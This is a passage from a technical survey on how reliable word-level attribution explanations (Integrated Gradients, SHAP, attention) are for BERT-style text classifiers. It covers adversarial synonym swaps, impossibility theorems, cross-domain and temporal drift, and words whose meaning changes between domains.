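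In one artificial task, ten-word sentences belonged to one class if they contained "John" and to the other if they contained "James". The correlation was close to 1, and only the name scored high. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the other class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7. On real texts, explanations were more stable for scientific abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics than for French press articles divided into information and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have a more distinctive vocabulary, but the two tasks also differ in language and text length.

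Explanations thus seem most stable when one word determines the class. The effect of "unpredictable" depends on the next noun, so the word's score probably varies more between runs than the score of "John" did. None of these studies tested ambiguous words separately.

### Differences caused by small rewordings

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for synonyms that change an explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Their algorithm works as follows:

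1. It blanks out each word in turn and measures how much the attribution scores change, then starts with the word that has the largest effect.
2. It looks up 15 candidate synonyms and discards those with a different part of speech.
3. It keeps the candidate that changes the scores most while the predicted class stays the same, and moves on to the next word until it reaches a limit on the share of replaced words.

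In one film review, the algorithm replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The probability of "positive" stayed at 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new IG scores fell below 0.2. The algorithm worked on all the models tested, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and had a much larger effect than substituting random synonyms.

The substitutions can change a sentence's meaning. The synonym list did not separate word senses, and "wattage" is a synonym for "power" only in the electrical sense. In a more obvious case from a follow-up paper, the same algorithm changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key".

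That follow-up, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, used a masked language model to suggest words that fit the context. Changing "press" to "hit" was enough to lower the correlation to −0.05, while the probability of "negative" went from 0.99 to 0.95. The paper also takes the size of the rewording into account:

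k = max (distance between the explanations / distance between the texts)

The maximum covers all nearby texts with the same predicted class. In the example, k is 30 for "hit" and only 1.1 for "newspaper", because "hit" changes the scores more and the meaning less.

Ordinary paraphrases change explanations less than these two attacks, which search for the worst case. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that paraphrasing film-review sentences lowered its stability score for SHAP explanations from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. For left-to-right models, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that token rankings and the top five tokens stayed similar on average after the prompt was paraphrased. The paper attributes the remaining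 variation to real changes in how the words depend on each other.

The same explanation could apply to some of the attacks. Ivankay and colleagues assume, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar texts with the same prediction. But texts that look similar to people may not be similar to a neural network. If removing "hit" affects the output differently from removing "press", the scores ought to differ. A deletion test on both versions would help show whether the difference in scores comes from the model or the method.

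### What a score leaves open

Even a perfectly stable score may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to infer from a feature's score how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. For example, the user may want to know whether the output would rise or fall. The theorem makes three assumptions:

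- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP have both properties.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

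Now take any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, and any rule for choosing between them from the scores alone. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the guaranteed probability of recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of recognising the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. These guarantees must hold for every model in the class, so a rule may still do well on many of them.

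An invented example with one feature shows why. The feature's value is 2, the baseline is 0, and every model outputs 0 at the baseline. By completeness, the feature's score must then equal the model's output when the feature is 2.

| Model | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises by 1 per unit | 2 | Output rises |
| Output rises by 2 per unit up to 1, then stays flat | 2 | No change |
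| Output rises by 3 per unit up to 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 2 | Output falls |

The score depends on everything between the baseline and the input, while the question concerns only the area around the input.

The theorem does not directly cover words that are either present or absent, because they do not vary continuously, but a similar ambiguity arises. Suppose a and b are each 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and the model's output is 2 · a · b, or a + b, or 2 · (a + b − a · b). When both words are present, IG from zero and Shapley values assign +1 to each word in all three cases. Yet removing one word lowers the output by 2 in the first case, by 1 in the second, and not at all in the third.

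In experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing on almost all tasks of this kind. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text classifiers, so how often the problem occurs there remains unknown.

The difficulty extends beyond complete and linear methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for gradients and several other kinds of explanation when the model's complexity is unrestricted. It adds that explanations can become informative if the user also knows something about the model's stability, such as how much the input can change before the prediction changes.

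### Ranking words that carry the same information

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about ranking features that tend to occur together. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every training run.
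- It is complete if it ranks every pair without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of IG and SHAP.

Their only assumption is the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one training run scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

If every training review contains either both "dull" and "boring" or neither, one run might learn 2 · dull + 1 · boring for the negative logit, and another might learn 1 · dull + 2 · boring. Both formulas give 3 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, so they fit the training data equally well. A complete ranking must put one word above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it gives the same order for both runs, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

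The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. Since the assumption contains most of the conclusion, the result's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Correlation alone does not make rankings unstable. In data on consumer loans, Caraker and colleagues found three groups of correlated features but no unstable rankings, because the features differed clearly in importance. In a breast cancer dataset, two nearly interchangeable measurements of tumour size swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between runs.

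These were tree-based models on tabular data. For text, the paper offers only what it calls preliminary evidence, from attention scores in DistilBERT fine-tuned five times on film-review sentences. The order of 14.5% of adjacent token pairs was unstable, including "not" and "bad", although the full rankings had an average correlation of 0.96. With five runs, a pair counts as unstable if even one run orders it differently.

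Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 training runs and accepting ties. In the example, "dull" and "boring" would each get 1.5. These averages fairly summarise what the training data support, but they describe neither of the two models. If the model from the first run is the one in use, "dull" has twice the effect of "boring" on its predictions. Averages can also take many runs to stabilise. For the two tumour measurements, averages over 25 models still swapped order 30% of the time.

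Bilodeau's theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a complete and linear method. Such methods exist, and IG is one of them. Caraker and colleagues are therefore wrong to cite the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe it as showing that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

### Asking the model directly

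Neither theorem prevents a user from answering a specific question by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the question is whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere in a range of width δ. They assume that the output cannot change faster than L per unit. Testing n random points in the range causes no false alarms and detects a real change with probability

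sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is roughly the share of the range in which a change must be visible. If it is 0.1, 22 runs detect the change 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together, reaching about 20,000 for one example with ten features, by the paper's estimate.

Questions about words often take less work to answer, because the user can write the changed text and run the classifier on it. One extra run is enough to find out whether a classifier would still predict "positive" if "steering" replaced "plot". The answer holds only for that pair of texts, and a general claim about how the classifier treats "unpredictable" needs many such pairs.

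Some attribution scores are already answers of this kind, including occlusion scores and, for sufficiently small changes, gradients. Bilodeau's theorem does not apply to occlusion scores because occlusion is not complete. Caraker's theorem also allows a faithful ranking of the words for one particular model, as long as the ranking is not required to stay the same after retraining.

### Agreement as evidence of faithfulness

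When methods disagree, a natural response is to trust the words that most of them highlight. Kamp and colleagues found some support for this in experiments on random labels. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose was also the furthest from an unbiased distribution. The same was true for types of token in four of the six.

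However, this pattern partly follows from geometry. If five methods are close to the uniform distribution and a sixth is far from it, the sixth must also be far from the other five. The comparison would look different if most methods shared a bias.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a ten-word sentence has one decisive word, and each method ranks it first 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine words, both methods are right in 49% of cases and agree on a wrong word in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If both choose the first word of the sentence whenever they are wrong, that falls to 84%. If they also fail on exactly the same sentences, they always agree and are right 70% of the time.

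Many methods are related, so they are likely to share errors. Unnormalised Sequential IG and occlusion give the same scores by construction, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. IG and Shapley values agreed on all three functions of a and b above, but their agreement did not show which function the model had computed. Agreement between a gradient method and one that hides words is better evidence, though both could still use an unsuitable baseline.

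Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because several different rankings can be faithful to the same prediction. For example, if a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and either word would be enough for a negative prediction, there is no reason to rank one above the other. *Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement between methods on more complex models and tasks, and argues that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate methods.

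Faithfulness tests are a better way to settle a disagreement, but they can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can determine which explanation looks more faithful. In the review that is both "dull" and "boring", an explanation that highlights only "dull" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that word alone is enough to preserve the prediction, but fails on comprehensiveness, because removing the word doesn't change the prediction.

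## Do attributions stay faithful in a new domain?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT on film reviews, finds that its attributions pass deletion tests, and then runs the classifier on car reviews. The attribution scores might no longer reflect what drives the output. The classifier might rely on different words, so a list of important words from film reviews would be out of date. Or it might rely on the same words even though they mean something else in car reviews.

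An attribution method fails only when its scores no longer reflect the classifier's output. If the classifier still treats "unpredictable" as praise, a positive score for the word in "unpredictable steering" is faithful, and it shows where the classifier went wrong.

Classifiers often lose accuracy in a new domain. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews and found that its F1 score fell from 0.93 on other film reviews to 0.62 on tweets. Explanations may get worse along with the predictions.

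### Faithfulness scores rose, and so did random ones

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) were the first to test this expectation, in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each of six review datasets: film-review sentences, long film reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods. They tested each model on its own domain and, without retraining, on two others.

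The study compared a random ranking with five attribution methods: attention, attention scaled by its gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients (IG) and DeepLift. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. To compare models, the study expresses comprehensiveness as a share of the fall in probability that an input of all zeros would cause:

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(zero input)]

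Negative falls count as zero. The study averages the result over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Many of the scores were higher in the new domain. For the Yelp model, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on film-review sentences and 0.23 on long film reviews. But the random ranking's score also rose, from 0.12 on Yelp to 0.17 and 0.19 on the film reviews. The table averages the study's results over the six tests in a model's own domain and the twelve in a new one.

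| Ranking | Own domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Each dataset appears once in the first column and twice in the second, so differences in text length or topic cannot explain the increase. The methods gained 0.03 to 0.06 on average, and the random ranking gained 0.04. IG's lead over random stayed at about 0.05, so its higher score alone is not evidence that its explanations improved.

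Part of the increase could come from the normalisation. Suppose deleting random words lowers the probability by 0.05, and a zero input has a probability of 0.50. If the model gives the full text a probability of 0.95, the normalised score is 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. If the model is less certain in a new domain and gives the full text 0.80, the same fall produces a score of 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. Deleting any word may also change a less certain model's predictions more.

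Sufficiency changed little on average but varied widely between datasets. For the Yelp model, the random ranking's sufficiency was 0.23 on Yelp, 0.41 on film-review sentences and 0.18 on long film reviews (higher is better here). Integrated gradients and gradient times input also scored 0.41 on the film-review sentences, no better than the random ranking.

Some methods did worse than a random ranking in the new domain. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on pantry reviews, the random ranking reached a comprehensiveness of 0.27. Attention scored 0.22, DeepLift 0.25, gradient times input 0.27 and IG 0.29. Attention was already no better than the random ranking on instrument reviews, where both scored 0.26.

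Scaled attention was the exception, scoring 0.51 on the pantry reviews and beating the random ranking on both measures in all 18 tests. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats the random ranking there, and they treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. Beating random is a sensible minimum, but their tests removed words in only one way, and Basu and Chakraborty later found that whether attention appears faithful can depend on how words are removed.

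### Models from different domains highlight different words

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether the important words change with the training domain. They gave the same texts to two models, one trained on the texts' own domain and one trained on another, and measured how many of the top-scored tokens the models shared. The table shows the range of this overlap over twelve pairs of models for the top 20% of tokens.

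| Ranking | Shared tokens |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 62–74% |
| Gradient times input | 61–72% |
| Attention | 41–60% |
| Scaled attention | 27–54% |
| DeepLift | 16–34% |
| Random | 20–24% |

According to IG, the models mostly relied on the same words, but according to scaled attention they often did not. Scaled attention did much better in the deletion tests, so its result deserves more weight.

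IG's high agreement may reflect something the models share regardless of their training domain, such as the encoder they all inherited from BERT. Two results from the retraining study described earlier support this explanation. Two runs on the same data shared roughly 72% of IG's top quarter of tokens, so changing the domain seems to reduce agreement little more than changing the random seed does. IG's attributions also barely differed between a trained classifier and one with random top layers.

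Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that it shows less reliance on accidental patterns in the training data, but DeepLift's agreement was close to chance, which could equally be noise. A useful control would train two models on the same domain with different seeds and measure how much their scaled-attention rankings agree. We could conclude that the domain changed the important words only if rankings differed more between domains than between seeds.

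The study gives four examples of these differences, all using scaled attention. For the review "Work great and sound good", models trained on reviews of instruments and digital music gave more weight to "sound good", while the pantry model gave more weight to "Work great". In a pantry review, the pantry model highlighted "delicious", while the two music models highlighted more general words like "good" and "would recommend". In a film review containing the phrase "painfully funny", the film models highlighted "funny", but the Yelp model gave most weight to "behavior".

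In a restaurant review, "behavior" may well refer to rude staff, but in this review it refers to the subject of a comedy. The highlight would look the same whether or not the Yelp model treated the word as part of a complaint, so it helps to ask about meaning separately.

### The same classifier on later texts

Language also changes over time within a domain. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on older texts and tested it on texts from the same period and from two later periods. They used six datasets and eight attribution methods, including LIME and two variants of SHAP.

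Each method's score is divided by the random ranking's score, so a value below 1 is worse than random. The table shows F1 and comprehensiveness for four of the datasets. Each cell gives the results for the same period, the next period and the latest period.

| Dataset | F1 of the classifier | Scaled attention | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.1, 87.5, 85.5 | 2.95, 2.96, 3.08 | 1.97, 1.97, 1.99 |
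| Digital music reviews | 69.3, 63.7, 58.2 | 2.71, 2.63, 2.52 | 2.11, 2.28, 2.14 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.3, 59.2, 61.0 | 2.52, 2.30, 2.27 | 1.66, 1.69, 1.65 |
| Possible misinformation | 71.1, 70.6, 73.5 | 2.85, 0.99, 1.06 | 1.96, 0.94, 0.91 |

Faithfulness often did not track accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues had expected the two to fall together. On digital music reviews, F1 fell by 11 points while both methods kept most or all of their lead over random. On the misinformation stories, F1 was slightly higher in the latest period than at the start, but comprehensiveness fell sharply. All eight methods scored between 0.83 and 1.18 in the two later periods, so none clearly beat the random ranking.

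The paper's discussion describes scaled attention as far better than random in every setting, but the paper's own result of 0.99 contradicts this. Scaled attention performed well on the other five datasets, but a developer cannot assume it will on a new one.

For the misinformation stories, a ratio near 1 could mean that the top-scored words had lost their influence on the prediction, or that deleting random words had become just as damaging. Reporting the two scores separately, as the earlier study did, would distinguish these cases.

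Zhao and colleagues also compared the words that scaled attention highlighted most often. For the misinformation stories, these included "web", "site" and "published" in the original period and "video", "social" and "post" in the latest one. The classifier had not changed, so the difference mainly reflects what the newer stories were about.

In recent Yelp reviews, "pretty" became more prominent, and the researchers found several reviews that used it to describe the food or the place. But a word cloud counts words by spelling, so it combines "a pretty room" with "pretty bad service". A word's frequency among the highlights could change because reviewers use it more often, because they use it with a new meaning, or because the classifier relies on it more or less than before.

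### Classifiers that read only the highlighted words

Both studies also tried to make explanations faithful by design. A method called FRESH takes the top-scored words from one model and trains a second model to classify texts from those words alone. However, the choice of words can itself reveal the label, as happened with the full stops and commas in Hsia and colleagues' experiment.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested 12 transfers to a new domain. In 5 of them, FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift did about as well as a model that read the full text. HardKuma, a related method that trains the selector and the classifier together, did about as well as a full-text LSTM in 9 of the 12, but the LSTM is a weaker model than the one FRESH was compared with.

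These counts make the methods look safer than they are, because they include every difference that was not statistically significant. For example, after training on film-review sentences, HardKuma had an F1 of 65.7 on long reviews, compared with 71.9 for the full-text model. The difference was not significant because HardKuma's F1 had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. FRESH could also do much worse than the full-text model. When trained on Yelp with scaled attention, it scored 59.3 on film-review sentences, compared with 86.8.

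Zhao and colleagues found that FRESH conflicted with the usual faithfulness measures. On news topics from the original period, the words DeepLift chose scored below random on sufficiency, with a ratio of 0.93, while those chosen by gradient times input scored 1.32. But FRESH reached an F1 of 86.7 with DeepLift's words and 81.5 with those from gradient times input. The researchers conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness.

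Another explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Sufficiency measures how the original model responds to the selected words, while FRESH measures what a newly trained model can learn from them. Suppose the original model relies on "gripping" and ignores "masterpiece". A method that selects "masterpiece" would be unfaithful to that model, but a new model could still learn to predict accurately from the word.

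### Can a change in scores predict a loss of accuracy?

If a classifier's attributions look very different on new texts, this might warn the developer that its accuracy will fall. Harkare and colleagues tested this idea with an attribution drift score:

drift(S, T) = 1 − cos(average scores on S, average scores on T)

S is the source domain, T is the target domain, and the average scores are token-level IG scores. The drift is 0 if the two vectors of averages point in the same direction. The researchers compared three versions of the drift score with the difference in F1 between source and target, across all twelve transfers among film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets.

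| Version | Correlation with the F1 gap |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 0.21 |
| One source model applied to both domains | 0.007 |
| One source model, only words found in both domains | 0.04 |

None of the versions was a useful predictor, but twelve transfers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Even if the transfers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.21 would run from about −0.4 to 0.7.

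Harkare and colleagues explain why two of the versions failed. With one model for both domains, drift was high for every transfer (0.72 to 0.96), so it could not distinguish easy transfers from hard ones. Restricting the comparison to shared words removed the domain-specific words that the researchers suspected of causing the errors, and left mostly general sentiment words such as "great" and "terrible", whose scores are stable.

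A more basic problem is that a change in an ambiguous word's score can be a good sign. In an invented example, a classifier gives "great" an average score of 0.6 and "unpredictable" 0.5 in film reviews. If both averages are the same in car reviews, the drift is 0, but the classifier is wrongly treating "unpredictable" as praise for a car. If it correctly gives "unpredictable" −0.5 there and "great" stays at 0.6, the drift is 0.82. Treating high drift as a warning would therefore flag the classifier that handled the change of meaning correctly.

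### Penalising high scores during training

After this negative result, Harkare and colleagues used attributions to change how the model learns. Their method, Attribution-Guided Masking, works as follows for each training text:

1. It multiplies each token's last-layer vector by the gradient of the classification loss, which gives the token a score.
2. It flags the tokens whose scores are in the top quarter by absolute size.
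3. It adds a penalty to the loss, equal to 0.1 times the average squared score of the flagged tokens.

The full method also replaces the flagged tokens with plausible alternatives from a masked language model. If the predicted label stays the same, the method trains the classifier to represent the original and edited texts similarly.

The researchers call the flagged tokens potentially spurious, but the method does not check whether they are domain-specific. It would flag "great" just as it would a Twitter username if "great" had a high score. The penalty therefore discourages the model from relying heavily on any single token, even one that reliably indicates sentiment.

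Harkare and colleagues evaluated the method by training RoBERTa on three of the four domains and testing it on the fourth, with eight random seeds. The table shows the absolute difference in F1 between the source domains and the target; lower is better. The last column gives the range for four established methods of training models to work across domains.

| Target domain | Full method | Penalty only | Random tokens flagged | Established methods |
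|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017–0.024 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.025–0.034 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.017–0.025 |
| Tweets | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.238–0.264 |

On tweets, the hardest target, the new method came second to Invariant Risk Minimization, which looks for a predictor that works in every training domain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped (0.235 to 0.256 and 0.218 to 0.266), so the test does not show which is better. On hotel reviews, the new method did worse than all four alternatives.

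The full method's advantage on Amazon reviews comes partly from measuring the gap as an absolute difference in performance between domains. All five models did better on Amazon reviews than on their source domains, and this improvement was counted as a gap. The full method had the smallest gap but also the lowest F1 on Amazon reviews, at 0.935, while the best of the other models reached 0.944.

The strongest evidence that attributions helped is that, on tweets, choosing tokens by attribution rather than at random reduced the gap from 0.261 to 0.244. But this difference is less than two standard errors, and random tokens did about as well on the three kinds of review. The study also lacks a plain RoBERTa model trained on the same three domains, so it cannot show how much of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the method rather than the more varied training data.

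In heat-maps of tweets, the ordinary RoBERTa model gave high scores to usernames, numbers and slang, while the new model's scores were much more even, as intended. The training penalty acts directly on this kind of score, so the more even scores mainly show that the training worked. The researchers did not delete the highlighted tokens from either model's input to check whether the scores were faithful.

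### Looking for a known shortcut

Attributions have been more useful for choosing between models when the developer already knew what might go wrong. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which of two models would do better in a new domain, using only ten labelled examples from it.

In one test, Singhal and colleagues used pairs of questions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and the same question with "good" and "bad" swapped. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly classify these questions as paraphrases. They therefore averaged the SHAP scores of the swapped words and used the result to rank the models. They designed similar measures for two shortcuts a model can take when deciding whether one sentence follows from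 another.

The table shows how often each approach picked the better of two RoBERTa models that differed mainly in how much target-domain data they were trained on. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test | Accuracy on ten examples | Measure designed for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Second sentence is a continuous part of the first | 90.6% | 91.3% |
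| Second sentence is a complete clause of the first | 81.6% | 87.1% |

The tailored measures did slightly better than counting correct answers, but poorly chosen measures did much worse. On the swapped-word test, four general-purpose measures were right only 57% to 74% of the time. The developer therefore has to know the shortcut in advance, and ten examples may be too few to show which measure is best.

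The attribution measures were also unreliable for comparing different types of model. On the same test, the average score of the swapped words identified the better model 93% of the time for one pair of RoBERTa and ELECTRA models, but only 17% of the time for ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Another measure almost always favored the same model regardless of which ten examples were used, and for some pairs that was always the wrong one. Attributions can therefore differ consistently between two models for reasons unrelated to the models' accuracy.

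These results help explain why the drift score failed. Singhal and colleagues compared different models on the same texts and looked at words connected with a specific error. The drift score combines the scores of many words and does not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones.

### What happens to highlights when a model adapts

A developer can also adapt a model to its new domain and use attributions to see what changed. Yüksel and Kamps (2025) did this for search models based on DistilBERT in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*. These models convert queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Training on artificial queries from the new domain raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.267 to 0.368 for financial questions and from 0.651 to 0.716 for COVID-19 research.

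In an example about investing in gold, IG gave more weight to "hedge" and "gold" after adaptation, whereas it had emphasised "is" and "french" for the original model. This is consistent with the model having learned financial vocabulary. But the study summed each word's scores over the 25 documents each model ranked highest, and these could differ between the two models, so some of the change may come from the documents.

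The analysis of titles is better controlled, because it compares both models on the same documents. The titles of COVID-19 papers had strongly negative total scores under the original model and positive ones under the adapted model. This change makes sense, because the adaptation had placed titles at the start of the documents. But the study did not test whether removing the titles or highlighted words changed the rankings, and its baseline was the padding token, which had performed poorly in Enguehard's tests.

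In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on an adapted model. They studied BERT classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts. The training data combined 105 health-related conversations with 108 descriptions of the "Cookie Theft" picture, and the test set contained 48 more descriptions.

The adapted model receives a prompt that names the source of the transcript and ends with "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token. It predicts the diagnosis by comparing words such as "healthy" and "dementia" at the mask. The study compared this model with an ordinary BERT classifier and with a classifier that received the same prompt but did not predict a word.

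The adapted model was the most accurate, at 82.9% compared with 80.8% for each of the others. On average, it classified one more transcript correctly out of 48 in each run. The ordinary classifier ranked transcripts by their probability of dementia slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.891 compared with 0.876.

To test faithfulness, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used IG to find the words that most supported a prediction of dementia. Masking these words should lower the predicted probability, and restoring them should raise it. The table shows how far the probability moved in the expected direction for the top 5%, 20% and 50% of tokens, averaged over five training runs. Negative values mean it moved in the opposite direction.

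| Model | Masking the top words | Restoring the top words |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model | 0.008, 0.006, −0.032 | −0.019, −0.035, −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.026, 0.014, 0.007 | 0.037, 0.081, 0.122 |
| Classifier with the same prompt | 0.030, 0.043, 0.026 | 0.028, 0.079, 0.123 |

The masking results are close to zero for all three models and vary a lot between runs. The models differ more clearly in the restoration test, where restoring the adapted model's top words lowered the probability of dementia when it should have raised it. As described in the paper, this test masks the selected words and then puts them back, which would give exactly the same numbers as the masking test. The numbers differ, so the starting text presumably had other words masked too.

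The difference most likely arises because the adapted model makes its prediction through words at the masked position. A change of domain cannot explain it, because all three models were trained on the same two collections, including descriptions of the same picture. The prompt alone cannot explain it either, because the classifier with the same prompt behaved like the ordinary classifier. A method can therefore improve accuracy across domains while making word-level explanations less reliable.

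The study did not include a random ranking, so it is unclear how bad the adapted model's results are. Masking half of a transcript might raise the probability of dementia whichever words are masked, perhaps because the text becomes less coherent. If masking random words had moved the probability further in the wrong direction, IG's ranking would still contain some information about the model.

The highlighted words are also difficult to interpret. The words that most supported a dementia prediction included "reach", "cookies" and "something", while "okay", "lid" and "uh" counted against it. Many of these words describe the picture or are common in ordinary conversation, and their scores depended on the attribution method. Of 20 words among IG's most positive and most negative, only 11 had the same sign under Partition SHAP. For example, "cookies" supported a dementia prediction under IG but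 opposed it under SHAP.

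## How can one check a word whose meaning changes between domains?

In the dementia study, two attribution methods gave "cookies" opposite signs when applied to the same classifier. A word can also get opposite signs in two domains because its meaning differs between them. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these has happened, and so needs further checks.

### How common such words are

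Many words in financial reports mean something different elsewhere. Researchers used to measure the tone of these reports by counting words from the Harvard dictionary, a general list developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, counted its negative words in 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008. By their classification, 73.8% of the occurrences were of words that are not typically negative in finance, such as "tax", "liability" and "vice", which in these reports usually refers to vice-presidents.

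This percentage is based on occurrences rather than distinct words, so frequent words dominate it. "Tax" and "costs" alone make up over 9% of the total. The errors also vary by company. "Mine" made up over a quarter of the "negative" words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines.

Only some words whose meaning changes between domains change their sense. "Vice" and "mine" each have unrelated senses, but "tax" means the same thing in any text, and only the sentiment attached to it differs. A sentiment classifier has to handle both kinds of change.

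A separate word list for each domain solves only part of the problem. Loughran and McDonald compiled 2,337 negative words for finance, but they point out that even in finance, the tone of "decrease" depends on whether "revenues" or "costs" comes next. The current version of their lists, the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, marks words that its editors later removed from a category.

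Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, built separate sentiment lexicons for 250 communities on the discussion site Reddit. For each community, they computed word vectors from its comments and linked each word to those with the most similar vectors. They then ran random walks along the links from positive seed words such as "love" and negative ones such as "awful". A word's score is

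score = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are its values from the positive and negative walks. "Soft" was positive in a community about women's perspectives and negative in one about sports, while "crazy" and "insane" showed the opposite pattern. For the quarter of shared words with the strongest sentiment, the Kendall correlation between these two communities was 0.41.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise. When Hamilton and colleagues tried the method on about 20 million words of modern English, its scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings. Both studies also score words without context, so they show that a word's evaluation often changes between domains, but not how often a model like BERT gets it wrong.

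### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to test attribution scores directly on ambiguous words in a text classifier. The closest work is an experiment on attention in *Start Making Sense(s)*. Rivière and Trott (2025) used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and looked for attention heads that linked "lamb" to the word before it. They examined two left-to-right models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M (14 million and 410 million parameters).

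To test whether these heads mattered, Rivière and Trott disabled the heads' attention and compared the effect with that of disabling control heads in the same layers. They measured how well the distance between a word's two vectors predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. In the intact models, this distance explained 15% and 52% of the variation in the ratings. In the smaller model's best layer, disabling the chosen heads reduced the explained variation by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the control heads did. In the larger model, the extra reduction averaged only 0.1 points across layers, and there was none in its best layer, perhaps because other heads perform the same function.

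In another test, the clue was moved away from "lamb", as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the smaller model's two chosen heads then attended mainly to "of", so it had earlier attended to "friendly" largely because that word came just before "lamb". An attribution score for a neighbouring word could mislead in the same way.

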